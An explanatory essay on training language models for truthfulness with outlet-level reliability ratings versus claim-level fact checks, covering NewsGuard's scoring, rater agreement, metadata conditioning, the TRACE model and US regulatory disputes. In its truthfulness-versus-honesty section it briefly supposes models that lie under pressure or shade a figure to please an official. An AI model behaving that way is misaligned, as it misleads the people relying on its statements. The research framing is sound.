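# Rating sources versus rating claims as the basis for teaching models truthfulness

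## What is rated, and how a rating reaches a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text, most of it from the web. During fine-tuning, which is later and narrower, developers shape its behaviour, for example so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Neither stage on its own gives a model truthfulness, which is a tendency to state what is true. To teach truthfulness, someone has to supply labels that separate true text from false. They can score an outlet, such as a newspaper or website, and apply that score to everything it publishes, or they can check individual statements and mark each one true or false.

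The need for labels comes from the way pretraining works. Web text contradicts itself. As Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out, it mixes conflicting claims from sources of uneven reliability. Suppose a hundred web pages give the opening year of a town's bridge, sixty of them 1931 and forty 1913. The standard pretraining objective, maximum likelihood, is to make this quantity as large as possible across all the training documents:

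L(x) = log π(x)

Here x is a document and π(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. On those hundred pages, a model scores best by giving 1931 a probability of 60% and 1913 a probability of 40%. The calculation doesn't use the year the bridge actually opened, so swapping the counts would make the model favor 1913.

Scattered mistakes do limited harm because each one turns up only once or twice, but mistakes that many sources share do more. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems with both right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers followed one consistent rule, training mostly gave the right ones no advantage. Popular myths are consistent in much the same way. For example, people who repeat the one about broken mirrors all give the same penalty, seven years of bad luck. A model also doesn't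 necessarily settle on one version and discard the other. When Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave models invented biographies that disagreed about a person's university or employer, the rival answers were still competing in the models' last layers.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining produces errors even from error-free data, because some facts follow no learnable pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. So labels on training text can remove one cause of false statements, but some of the correction has to happen later, on what the model itself writes.

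### Outlets, articles and claims

A source rating scores the reliability of a whole outlet or its web domain. An imaginary regional newspaper, the *Harbour Gazette*, might get 90 out of 100 because it names its reporters and prints corrections. The company NewsGuard sells scores of roughly this kind. An article rating applies to one piece, as when a reviewer reads the *Gazette*'s report on a new bypass and marks it "mostly accurate". A claim rating is a verdict, from a person or a program, on one statement. For example, "The bypass cost £40 million" would be rated false if the council's accounts showed £48 million. Fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes publish verdicts like that.

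All three ratings can be correct at once. A good newspaper ran a mostly accurate article with a wrong number in it.

*A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) describes research at each of these levels and at the level of the individual social media user. The levels are easy to confuse because a label at one level often comes from another. If a dataset marks the bypass sentence "true" simply because the *Gazette* scores 90, the sentence has a source-derived label, and nobody has checked the sentence itself. This is a weak label, one that takes little work to produce and that people use in place of a careful label, knowing it will be wrong some of the time. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets* (Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues, 2024) explains that judging outlets takes far less work than judging stories, but that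 stories from the same outlet vary in accuracy, and a poor outlet also prints things that are true.

Article ratings play a smaller part in what follows because an article mixes facts with opinion and context, and can be partly true and partly false. Thibault and colleagues give this reason for restricting their own analysis of labels to short claims. A single sentence can pose the same difficulty. "The bypass opened in May, cost £40 million and cut journey times by a third" contains three atomic claims, which are short statements with one checkable fact each. A checker could reach a different verdict on every one. The checker may be a professional, a group of laypeople or a verifier. A verifier is a program, usually a language model with access to search, that judges whether evidence supports a claim.

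### Truthfulness, honesty and faithfulness

Two other properties sound like truthfulness, and a label that teaches one of them may not teach the others. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate truthfulness from honesty with three conditions, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
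- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system is truthful if it is both honest, meaning it states only what it believes, and undeluded, meaning its beliefs are true. Honesty alone is not enough, because a model that picked up the £40 million figure from the *Gazette* and repeats it in good faith is honest but wrong. A model that has the right figure but gives the lower one to please the mayor is also dishonest. A model that never states anything gets a perfect score on tests of truthfulness and honesty, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for usefulness as well.

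People disagree about what it means for a model to "believe" something. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They measure honesty by comparing that answer with what the model states under pressure, and what they call accuracy by comparing it with the facts. They complain that developers often pass off tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model that merely knows more look more honest.

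Source ratings and claim ratings are both tools for truthfulness. A "false" label on the £40 million sentence is about a road, not about what any model believes. Evans and colleagues think truthfulness is a better target than honesty because it can be checked without reading a model's beliefs. It also closes a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

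Faithfulness is agreement with a given document, whether or not the document is accurate. Bashlovkina and colleagues give the example of a bogus recipe for an omelette made from cow eggs. A summary that conveys every step is faithful, even though cows don't lay eggs. Likewise, a faithful summary of the *Gazette*'s report has to include the £40 million.

A rating can also mark a true answer as wrong. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) describe two rules for marking an answer as wrong. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail is untrue. If the reference answer is "£48 million" and a model correctly replies "£48 million, paid over three years", the reply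 fails under reference faithfulness but passes under factual correctness.

A verifier that compares a claim with a web page measures faithfulness to that page, so its verdict depends on the page being correct and complete. Source ratings have a similar weakness, because trusted publishers make mistakes. A model that learned to agree with the *Gazette*, for example, would get the bypass wrong. Bashlovkina and colleagues call a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers "trusted source alignment", and they draw it as mostly, but not wholly, inside truthfulness for this reason.

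### Four routes into training

A rating affects a model only if it changes what the model learns from. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to do this during pretraining. Its scores measured offensive language, leaks of personal information and untidy code, but the formulas accept any score R, including one for reliability.

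The simplest route is to drop text. The developer picks a threshold t and changes the objective to

L(x) = log π(x) if the document's average score is above t, and 0 otherwise.

A model learns nothing from a document that contributes zero, so in practice the developer deletes it. With a threshold of 60, the developer keeps the *Gazette* and deletes a hoax site with a score of 20. But this also removes the hoax site's grammar, vocabulary and any accurate claims. Korbak and colleagues argue that heavy filtering makes a model less capable, since good text is already scarce, and that less varied data can make it less robust. It is also odd to hope that a model will handle myths well if it has never been trained on any.

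Weighting is gentler because it keeps every passage. It multiplies each passage's term in the training objective by exp(R/β), where R is the passage's score and β is a number the developer chooses. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, the best passages count about 7.4 times as much as the worst. Halving β raises the ratio to about 55. Evans and colleagues propose a similar approach, giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts, and less to unreliable material.

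A developer can also put a tag before each passage, one for passages that score above the threshold and another for those below. The model trains on all the passages and learns what kind of text tends to follow each tag, including what bad text looks like. When people later use the model, the operator places the "good" tag at the start, and the model continues in the manner of the text that carried it. This method depends on the model having learned the right distinction. If high-scoring outlets also share a sober prose style, the model may learn to associate the tag with that style instead.

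The remaining route uses ratings of the model's own answers, usually during fine-tuning. A person or program can pick the better of two answers, which is called a preference, and training then makes the chosen answer more likely. The rater can also score an answer with a number, called a reward, which the model learns to increase by trial and error. This method is called reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, and p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. That is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when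 it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Source ratings fit the routes that work on existing text, because a single score for the *Gazette*'s domain covers every page it has ever put online, provided the developer has kept the pages' addresses. Claim ratings can use the same routes in principle, and Evans and colleagues propose training on text with annotations about its truth, but the amount of checking required is an obstacle. Nakov and colleagues regard checking every suspicious claim online as impossible, by hand or by machine, and a pretraining collection also holds a vast number of claims that nobody has identified as suspicious. Finer labels may well be worth having, since Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better on individual sentences or lines than on whole documents.

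Claim ratings have the advantage over source ratings when a developer rates the model's own answers. No outlet published those answers, so they have no source rating. A developer can get around this by rewarding answers that cite highly rated outlets or agree with them, but that trains trusted source alignment, so the model also learns the *Gazette*'s mistake. Claim ratings apply directly. A verifier splits each answer into atomic claims, checks each one and turns the verdicts into a reward. It only has to check what the model writes during training, not the whole web.

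Developers can also use source ratings without teaching the model anything. Many models now search the web before they answer, and a developer can use ratings to filter or weight the pages that come back. *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting evidence, suggests adding trustworthiness scores to its method in this way. The model itself does not change, so without the ratings it treats the hoax site exactly as it did before. Evans and colleagues observe that looking facts up in reliable sources shifts much of the problem of truthfulness onto building those sources. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) is designed to measure whether a model can judge sources without such help. It gives a model documents of very different quality, each with its web address, and checks whether the model ignores the bad ones. A developer could train that skill, but not by giving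 the model a list of approved sites.

### Three positions

People who favour rating sources rely on track records. Nakov and colleagues argue that an outlet that has published false stories is more likely to do so again, so its score can be applied to a new article as soon as it appears, long before a fact-checker could get to it. People who favour rating claims reply that statements, not outlets, are true or false, and that nobody can determine what the bypass cost from a score for the *Gazette*.

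A third position is to estimate the reliability of sources and the credibility of claims together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of methods that start with no ratings, only conflicting claims and a record of who made them. A source gains reliability when its claims turn out to be true, and a claim gains credibility when reliable sources support it. Because each estimate depends on the other, the program updates them in turn until the numbers settle. In the survey's example, the most common figure for the height of Mount Everest in a set of search results was 29,035 feet. A simple vote would have picked it over Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 feet, which Li and colleagues take to be correct. A method that rated Wikipedia as more reliable than the other sites could pick 29,029 feet instead.

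The three positions differ on how well a source's score predicts whether a particular claim is true, what happens to the errors a reliable outlet prints, and how easily someone could game the ratings to get a model to repeat falsehoods.

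## The case for rating sources

A regional newspaper that publishes fifty articles a day, with ten checkable claims in each, makes more than 180,000 such claims a year. A single score for the newspaper covers all of them, including the ones nobody has checked yet. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) explain in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that misinformation researchers often score whole websites because fact-checkers can only check a small fraction of what people post each day.

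People who favour source ratings also argue that a rater can judge an outlet's methods without taking sides on its conclusions. A claim checker has to decide who is right about a vaccine or an election, and half the audience may reject the verdict. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives the example that there is no liberal or conservative way to run a system for posting corrections. Publishers can also act on criticism of their methods. NewsGuard counts more than 2,000 websites that improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

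The case for rating sources assumes, as Lin and colleagues state, that journalistic standards differ systematically between sites, so that Reuters generally produces better work than Infowars. They accept that one score cannot capture how much the stories on a site vary, but they consider the loss of precision worthwhile because checking each item would take too much time and money.

### How NewsGuard builds a score

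NewsGuard employs journalists who mark each website pass or fail on nine criteria. A website earns a criterion's points only if it passes.

| What the site has to do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing false or badly misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
| Correct errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handle the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
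| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Label advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Say who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Name its writers and give contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. Satire sites and platforms that host users' posts get a written description but no score. If an analyst expects a site to fail a criterion, the company contacts the publisher for comment, and a senior editor and both chief executives review the result before publication.

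The *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative American news site, discusses its own score of 80 in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, a critical article from June 2026. The site received two deductions, neither for a false statement. It lost 7.5 points for naming its owner only on its terms-of-service page and 12.5 for advancing a conservative point of view without declaring it.

The top criterion is different from the rest, because an analyst can only fail a site on it by finding false or misleading claims. So a source rating already has some claim checking inside it, done on a sample of the site's output. That part carries less weight than one might expect. A site that failed the top two criteria and passed the other seven would score exactly 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". (A site that bad would probably fail on corrections too, and drop to 47.5.)

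The points can also mislead in the other direction. NewsGuard concedes that excellent outlets in dangerous countries, where reporters stay anonymous for their safety, get 95 instead of 100. To meet the corrections criterion, an established site normally has to have published at least one correction in the past year, so if the *Gazette* corrects its £40 million bypass figure, having made the mistake helps its score.

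NewsGuard warns in its *Rating Process and Criteria* for television that a programme's score reflects its general standards and cannot predict lapses in a given broadcast.

### How far raters agree

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 web domains in total, to see whether the scores were more than one company's opinion. If they weren't, a developer would have little reason to train on them.

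| Rating set | Domains rated | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | The nine criteria above |
| Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | Accuracy and transparency, coded from existing lists of problem sites |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Factual reporting and bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Low credibility only; a site is either listed or not |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and bias of sampled articles |
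| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 | How much they trusted each site |

Lin and colleagues put every set of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair, using the sites both had rated. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, or from 0.32 to 0.90 when Lin and colleagues compared only the order in which raters ranked the sites.

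The raters agreed much less about where to set a cutoff. Four-fifths of the domains in the fact-checkers' set scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of those in Ad Fontes Media's. This is partly because the fact-checkers' sixty sites included eighteen that published fake news. Still, a developer who deletes all text from domains below a fixed score would get a very different training set depending on whose scores they used. Raters can also differ widely on a single site, as with Common Dreams, a left-leaning site that got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

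Lin and colleagues then merged the sets into one score per domain. Most of the grid was empty because no rater had covered every site, so they first filled the gaps by imputation. A program modelled how the ratings relate to one another and, column by column, estimated each site's missing scores from the ones it had. It left the real ratings unchanged. The fact-checkers' column had 60 real ratings, so the program supplied more than 99% of it. Lin and colleagues produced several filled-in grids with different settings and kept the one whose columns correlated best on average. That choice favours agreement, so the correlations between the original ratings are better evidence that raters agree than those calculated after imputation. In their simulations, though, the method recovered deliberately hidden scores fairly well.

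The last step was principal component analysis. Some raters had scored several qualities, so the grid had sixteen columns, r₁ to r₁₆. The analysis looks for a single weighted sum

PC1 = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₆r₁₆

with the weights chosen so that PC1 varies as much as possible from site to site, while the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the columns mostly move together, one such sum captures most of what is in them. Here it captured 68% of the variation. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives Reuters 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0.00. The public version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, which the company does not allow others to publish, but Lin and colleagues got very similar results with them included.

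### Why agreement is not accuracy

Lin and colleagues conclude that the differences between sites "may be veridical", and the hedge is deserved. Suppose rater i gives a site the score

rᵢ = q + b + eᵢ

where q is how accurate the site really is, b is an error that all the raters share, and eᵢ is that rater's own error. The shared error might be a soft spot for old, well-designed, well-known publications. If the three parts are independent and their variances are Q, B and E, the correlation between any two raters is

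(Q + B) / (Q + B + E)

Q and B appear only as a sum, so the correlation can't be used to separate them. If E = 0.5, raters correlate at 0.8 both when Q = 2 and B = 0 and when Q = 1 and B = 1. An average over many raters would track accuracy perfectly in the first case, but would correlate with it at only 0.71 in the second. Principal component analysis doesn't help, because it extracts whatever the raters have in common, including b. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias shared by all the sources will carry over into the merged scores.

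There is reason to think that b is not zero, because the six sets of ratings are not independent. The Iffy index takes its sites from Media Bias/Fact Check's low ratings, and Lasser and colleagues compiled theirs from other organisations' lists. The fact-checkers reported how much they trusted each site, which must depend partly on its reputation. Agreement does rule out widespread contradiction among the raters, which would have meant that most of them were wrong. But only a comparison with checked claims can separate q from b.

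Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, compared NewsGuard with the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates the risk of a site carrying disinformation. They had themselves assessed Italian news sites for GDI, and 31 of those also had NewsGuard scores. Both organisations passed the same 20 sites and failed the same four. The other seven passed with NewsGuard and failed with GDI. The two organisations therefore agreed on 77% of the sites, but about 61% agreement would be expected by chance, given how many sites each one passed.

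Pratelli and Petrocchi also matched the two lists of criteria. Every NewsGuard criterion had some counterpart among GDI's fifteen, but the match was weak for the criterion closest to truthfulness, which covers false content. On the criteria they shared, the two organisations tended to agree about the writing, such as whether headlines fit the story and whether the language was sensational. They disagreed about whether a site had published statements about its ownership, funding and editorial independence. Pratelli and Petrocchi rightly call this "very odd", since whether a site has a page naming its owner is a matter of fact. They suspect the disagreement comes from how each organisation's reviewers did the work.

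### Scoring the rest of the web

According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the company covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news. But most of the web isn't news, and pretraining data includes forums, shops, blogs and millions of sites that no journalist will ever review. A developer would need predicted scores for those.

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CrediBench*, tried to predict them from the text on each site and the links between sites. Each of their monthly snapshots of the web has over 40 million domains and about a billion links. For the right answers they used the merged scores from Lin and colleagues, training on 60% of the rated domains and holding back 20% for the final test. On the 0-to-1 scale, the average errors on the December 2024 snapshot were:

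| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always guess the average score | 0.167 |
| Language model given only the domain name | 0.162 |
| The same model with web search | 0.158 |
| Links between sites | 0.128 |
| Text on the site | 0.118 |
| Text and links, averaged over successive months | 0.107 |

On NewsGuard's 100-point scale, an error of 0.107 would be about 11 points. This is about a third less than the error from guessing, but still large enough to put many sites on the wrong side of a 60-point threshold, and the largest error was about 52 points. The program also learns to imitate human raters, so any bias they share will carry over to its ratings of 40 million domains.

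Kondrup and colleagues report 85% accuracy on a second task, sorting sites into credible and not credible. Nearly all the labels for that task come from lists of phishing sites, which impersonate real businesses to steal passwords, and of legitimate sites used for comparison. A classifier trained on the misinformation labels alone was right only 47% of the time when tested on every type of site, so recognizing a phishing site evidently takes different skills from recognizing a careless newspaper.

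The language model in the table is a cheaper source of ratings. Yang and Menczer argued in *Large Language Models Can Rate News Outlet Credibility* (2023) that a developer could simply ask a model for them. Kondrup and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and got scores barely better than guessing the same score for every outlet. It also declined to rate about 20% of the domains in this task, nearly always because it had too little information about them. With web search, it declined about 5%. Newer, stronger models may well do better. But a model's rating of an outlet is based on the same web text that the ratings are supposed to sort, so using it as a training label risks reinforcing what the model has already learned from that text.

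### What AI companies do with the ratings

In February 2023 NewsGuard announced that it would license its ratings to AI companies in machine-readable form, and it recommended them for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. There is little evidence that anyone has trained a model this way. The Washington Free Beacon could not establish which AI companies had bought the ratings, since NewsGuard doesn't name its clients. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train on the data, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not reply. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said that AI companies do not license its ratings of American sites and have used only FailSafe for AI, a product covering Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. It is not public whether any customer trains on that subset or uses it to filter search results, so the Free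 Beacon's evidence does not fully support its headline, which has NewsGuard "helping to train AI models".

The use of ratings in search is easier to document, because NewsGuard does it itself. In 2026 the company launched a chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, including newspapers, opinion sites, hospital systems, universities and local governments. The ratings therefore determine which pages the model can read when it searches. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that publishers receive a share of the revenue when the chatbot cites them, and that European marketing partners keep half the subscription income from readers they bring in. NewsGuard says that it never charges publishers for a rating and that it discloses conflicts of interest, but it now has a financial tie to some of the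 outlets it rates.

Since May 2026, NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has also shown the ratings inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with a score beside each source the chatbot cites (NewsGuard, 2026). A subscriber who gets an answer based on TASS, the Russian state news agency, sees a score of 15 out of 100, but the extension doesn't change the answer. NewsGuard, which has a financial interest in the argument, argues that users need the warning because leading chatbots repeat false claims 29% of the time when its testers prompt them on controversial news topics. It attributes these errors to the sources the chatbots draw on.

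### The charge of political bias

The *Free Beacon*'s main complaint is that NewsGuard rates China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department runs, above conservative American outlets. China Daily scores 44.5, while Newsmax scores 20, The Federalist 17.5 and One America News 22.5. The site argues that a model trained on these scores would treat Chinese propaganda as more reliable than much of the American right. It also counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who had donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, against six who had donated to Republicans, and it cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets score higher on average.

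Skibinski called the comparison between Newsmax and China Daily cherry-picked. Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above China Daily, and Fox scores 20 points higher than its left-leaning rival MSNBC. In a petition to the US government, NewsGuard (2026) adds that the conservative *Washington Examiner* outscores the liberal *Daily Beast*. On this account, Newsmax did badly because NewsGuard's analysts found enough false claims there to fail it on the 22-point criterion, but did not find enough at China Daily.

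A gap in average scores could come from biased raters or from a real difference in accuracy, and either explanation allows for a few high-scoring conservative outlets. To distinguish between them, someone would have to check a fair sample of claims from outlets on each side and compare the results with the scores.

The China Daily case does expose a more specific fault, which has little to do with left and right. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski defended this rule because the alternative is to guess, but conceded that, given China's control over information, the paper may publish false claims that nobody can prove false. A government that suppresses evidence can therefore raise the score of its own press. Without the 22 points at stake, China Daily would score 22.5, the same as One America News. NewsGuard's criteria allow it to fail a state-owned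 outlet for uncritically quoting its owner's falsehoods, but China Daily was still passing in June 2026.

How much this would affect a model depends on how a developer used the scores. A cut-off at 60 would remove both China Daily and Newsmax from the training data, so their order would make no difference. Under the weighting formula exp(R/β), with β at 0.5, each passage from China Daily would count about 1.6 times as much as one from Newsmax. Gene Hamilton, the president of the conservative legal group America First Legal, told the *Free Beacon* that it would be better not to rate Chinese outlets at all. A developer would still have to choose a weight for their text.

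The *Free Beacon* has an interest in the matter because NewsGuard rates it, but it also found what looks like a mistake in NewsGuard's report on the site. The report had cited one article, about voter registration through medical software, as an example of false information. After the *Free Beacon* produced web pages supporting the article, NewsGuard removed the example without admitting an error or changing the site's score.

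### Government action against raters

American regulators have taken up the bias complaint, so far mainly through advertising, where agencies use ratings to decide which sites to spend their clients' money on. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its methods and journalistic materials. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the company had handed over more than 41,000 pages when it asked the agency in January 2026 to drop the demand. NewsGuard sued in February, alleging retaliation for its journalism. The FTC denied retaliating and refused NewsGuard's request in March.

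The FTC has also restricted NewsGuard's customers. When it approved the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, it set a condition that in effect bars Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In April 2026 the FTC and a group of states accused three more advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding on common standards against "misinformation", and named NewsGuard and GDI in the complaint. The settlement stops those agencies from directing advertising money according to a site's journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC then withdrew its demand for records, saying it no longer needed them. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made its position worse.

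A federal judge declined in April to block the FTC's actions while the lawsuit continues, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the agency is punishing it for its views on conservative news sites (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). The appeal court in Washington heard the case on 6 October, and the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the company had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

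The merger condition and the settlement apply to advertising agencies, and neither stops an AI developer from licensing source ratings. But in a 2024 letter about NewsGuard, Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, questioned whether technology companies that rely on its products are acting in "good faith" under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what they host and remove.

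## How models are trained on source labels, and what they learn

There is little evidence that any AI company has trained a model on outlet scores, so the best guide to what a model would learn from them is research on related methods. Developers already filter web text for quality, and researchers have tried putting web addresses in front of documents, fine-tuning on reliability scores, and tagging sources as good or bad.

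### Filtering for apparent quality

A quality filter usually scores a page by how closely it resembles text from chosen sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained a simple classifier to use word patterns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the forum Reddit from a random sample of the web. The classifier gives any new document a probability of belonging to the first group, and the developer favours documents with high probabilities.

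The filter does not favor reliable news, even though mainstream news makes up much of the Reddit material, led by the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. Gururangan and colleagues ran it on about 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it rates poorly, and the two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). If the test covered all of those articles, it would have detected a gap of about two percentage points in the share of articles below any given score, so any real difference must be small.

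The filter responds to topic and style instead. On opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, writing about Donald Trump and the presidential election raised the score by 35 percentage points compared with writing about food. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. On essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter therefore favours long, impersonal articles about elections, even when they come from a hoax site.

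This was one design, and filters have changed since 2020. But a filter that learns only from prose will have trouble detecting an unreliable outlet that writes like a reliable one.

### Web addresses in front of documents

A developer can also keep all the text and show the model where each piece came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each training document. The model had to predict only the text that followed the domain. They left the domains out for the last tenth of training, because a model that had always seen them did badly without them.

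The training did not use any reliability ratings, so the model had to work out for itself what each domain's text was like. The main experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and measured text in tokens (words or pieces of words). One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

| Training | TruthfulQA | Average of ten tests |
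|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 160 billion tokens | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| The same amount, after a stricter quality filter | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary, 240 billion tokens | 37.8% | 56.7% |
| With web domains, 160 billion tokens | 38.5% | 56.7% |

Training with the domains helped about as much as training on an extra 80 billion tokens of text. It also produced the best TruthfulQA score, but this is weak evidence that knowing the source makes a model more truthful. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on each score. More data or a stricter filter also gave most of the gain.

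Gao and colleagues then replaced every domain with a random string, so that all of Wikipedia's pages began with the same one. The average score stayed at 56.7%. The model evidently needed only a sign of which documents belonged together, not Wikipedia's name or reputation. Short topic labels written by another model worked nearly as well. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may discover which groups of documents are useful and learn more from those. Alternatively, it may organise the text better without distinguishing good text from bad. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

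Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, offer some support for the first. They trained models on a mix of useful synthetic facts and junk, with junk making up seven-eighths of the training. When the junk looked like random facts, the models stored much less of the useful material. They stored more of it when the useful text was preceded by a special token, which stood in for a domain name. With the token, models that saw each useful fact 300 times stored as much as models that saw it 100 times without any junk. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritise them. But the useful facts stood out because they were repeated, not because they were true, and a hoax site can also repeat its stories.

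A web address can also change how a trained model answers questions. Gao and colleagues gave common-sense questions to a model trained with domains. It scored 54.7% with no address before the question, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. The model's stored knowledge was the same each time, so the address must have changed how it used that knowledge. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, which can only be due to the wording of the name. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the address of a careful newspaper would make a model's statements more accurate.

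### Fine-tuning on reliability scores

Ratings do enter the training labels in *TRACE* (2026), by Chandra, El Filali and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small model with a billion parameters to read a text and give it a reliability score between 0.1 and 1. Each outlet's base score was a weighted average of its ratings from three organisations:

base score = 0.4 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes Media + 0.25 × NewsGuard

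Most of the texts came from reliable outlets, so few had middling or low scores. Chandra and colleagues created more examples with such scores by damaging the texts in eight ways and multiplying the base score by a factor for each kind of damage. They got the factors by asking three language models how much of the original information a reader could still recover. If the *Harbour Gazette* has a base score of 0.9, its false sentence about the £40 million bypass also scores 0.9 before any damage.

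| Version of the sentence | Factor | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1 | 0.90 |
| With stray punctuation marks | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| With word endings cut off | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| With the number changed or deleted | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| With the meaning reversed | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The false original gets the highest label of the five. Reversing a false sentence can make it true, but the formula still cuts its score by 60%. The labels therefore combine an outlet's reputation with the amount of damage to the text, and neither shows whether the claim is true.

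Chandra and colleagues kept each outlet's texts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so the model could not score a test text by recognising its outlet. On articles about the 2024 election, the model's average error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for similar models without the fine-tuning. The main test, however, used held-out texts with the same kind of label, so a low error on that test shows that the model learned the formula behind the labels, not that it can tell true claims from false ones.

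The system also produces reasons for each score, which a second model writes after seeing the text and the score. When Chandra and colleagues changed the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the reasons changed to match 89% of the time. They count this as a success because the reasons fit the score, but it also means a wrong score will usually come with a plausible justification.

### Teaching a model which source to believe

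TRACE produces a model that grades text, but a developer who wants truthful answers needs a model that learns more from reliable sources as it trains. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can produce such a model. The experiments mainly used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people.

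1. They replaced each person's name with a random alias. Cleopatra, for example, might become "xyz".
2. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model read questions and answers about the aliases, such as one stating that xyz was a queen. It also read separate definitions, each made of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". There were two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers. Definitions with the second never did, so one might link an alias to Socrates when the answers described somebody else.
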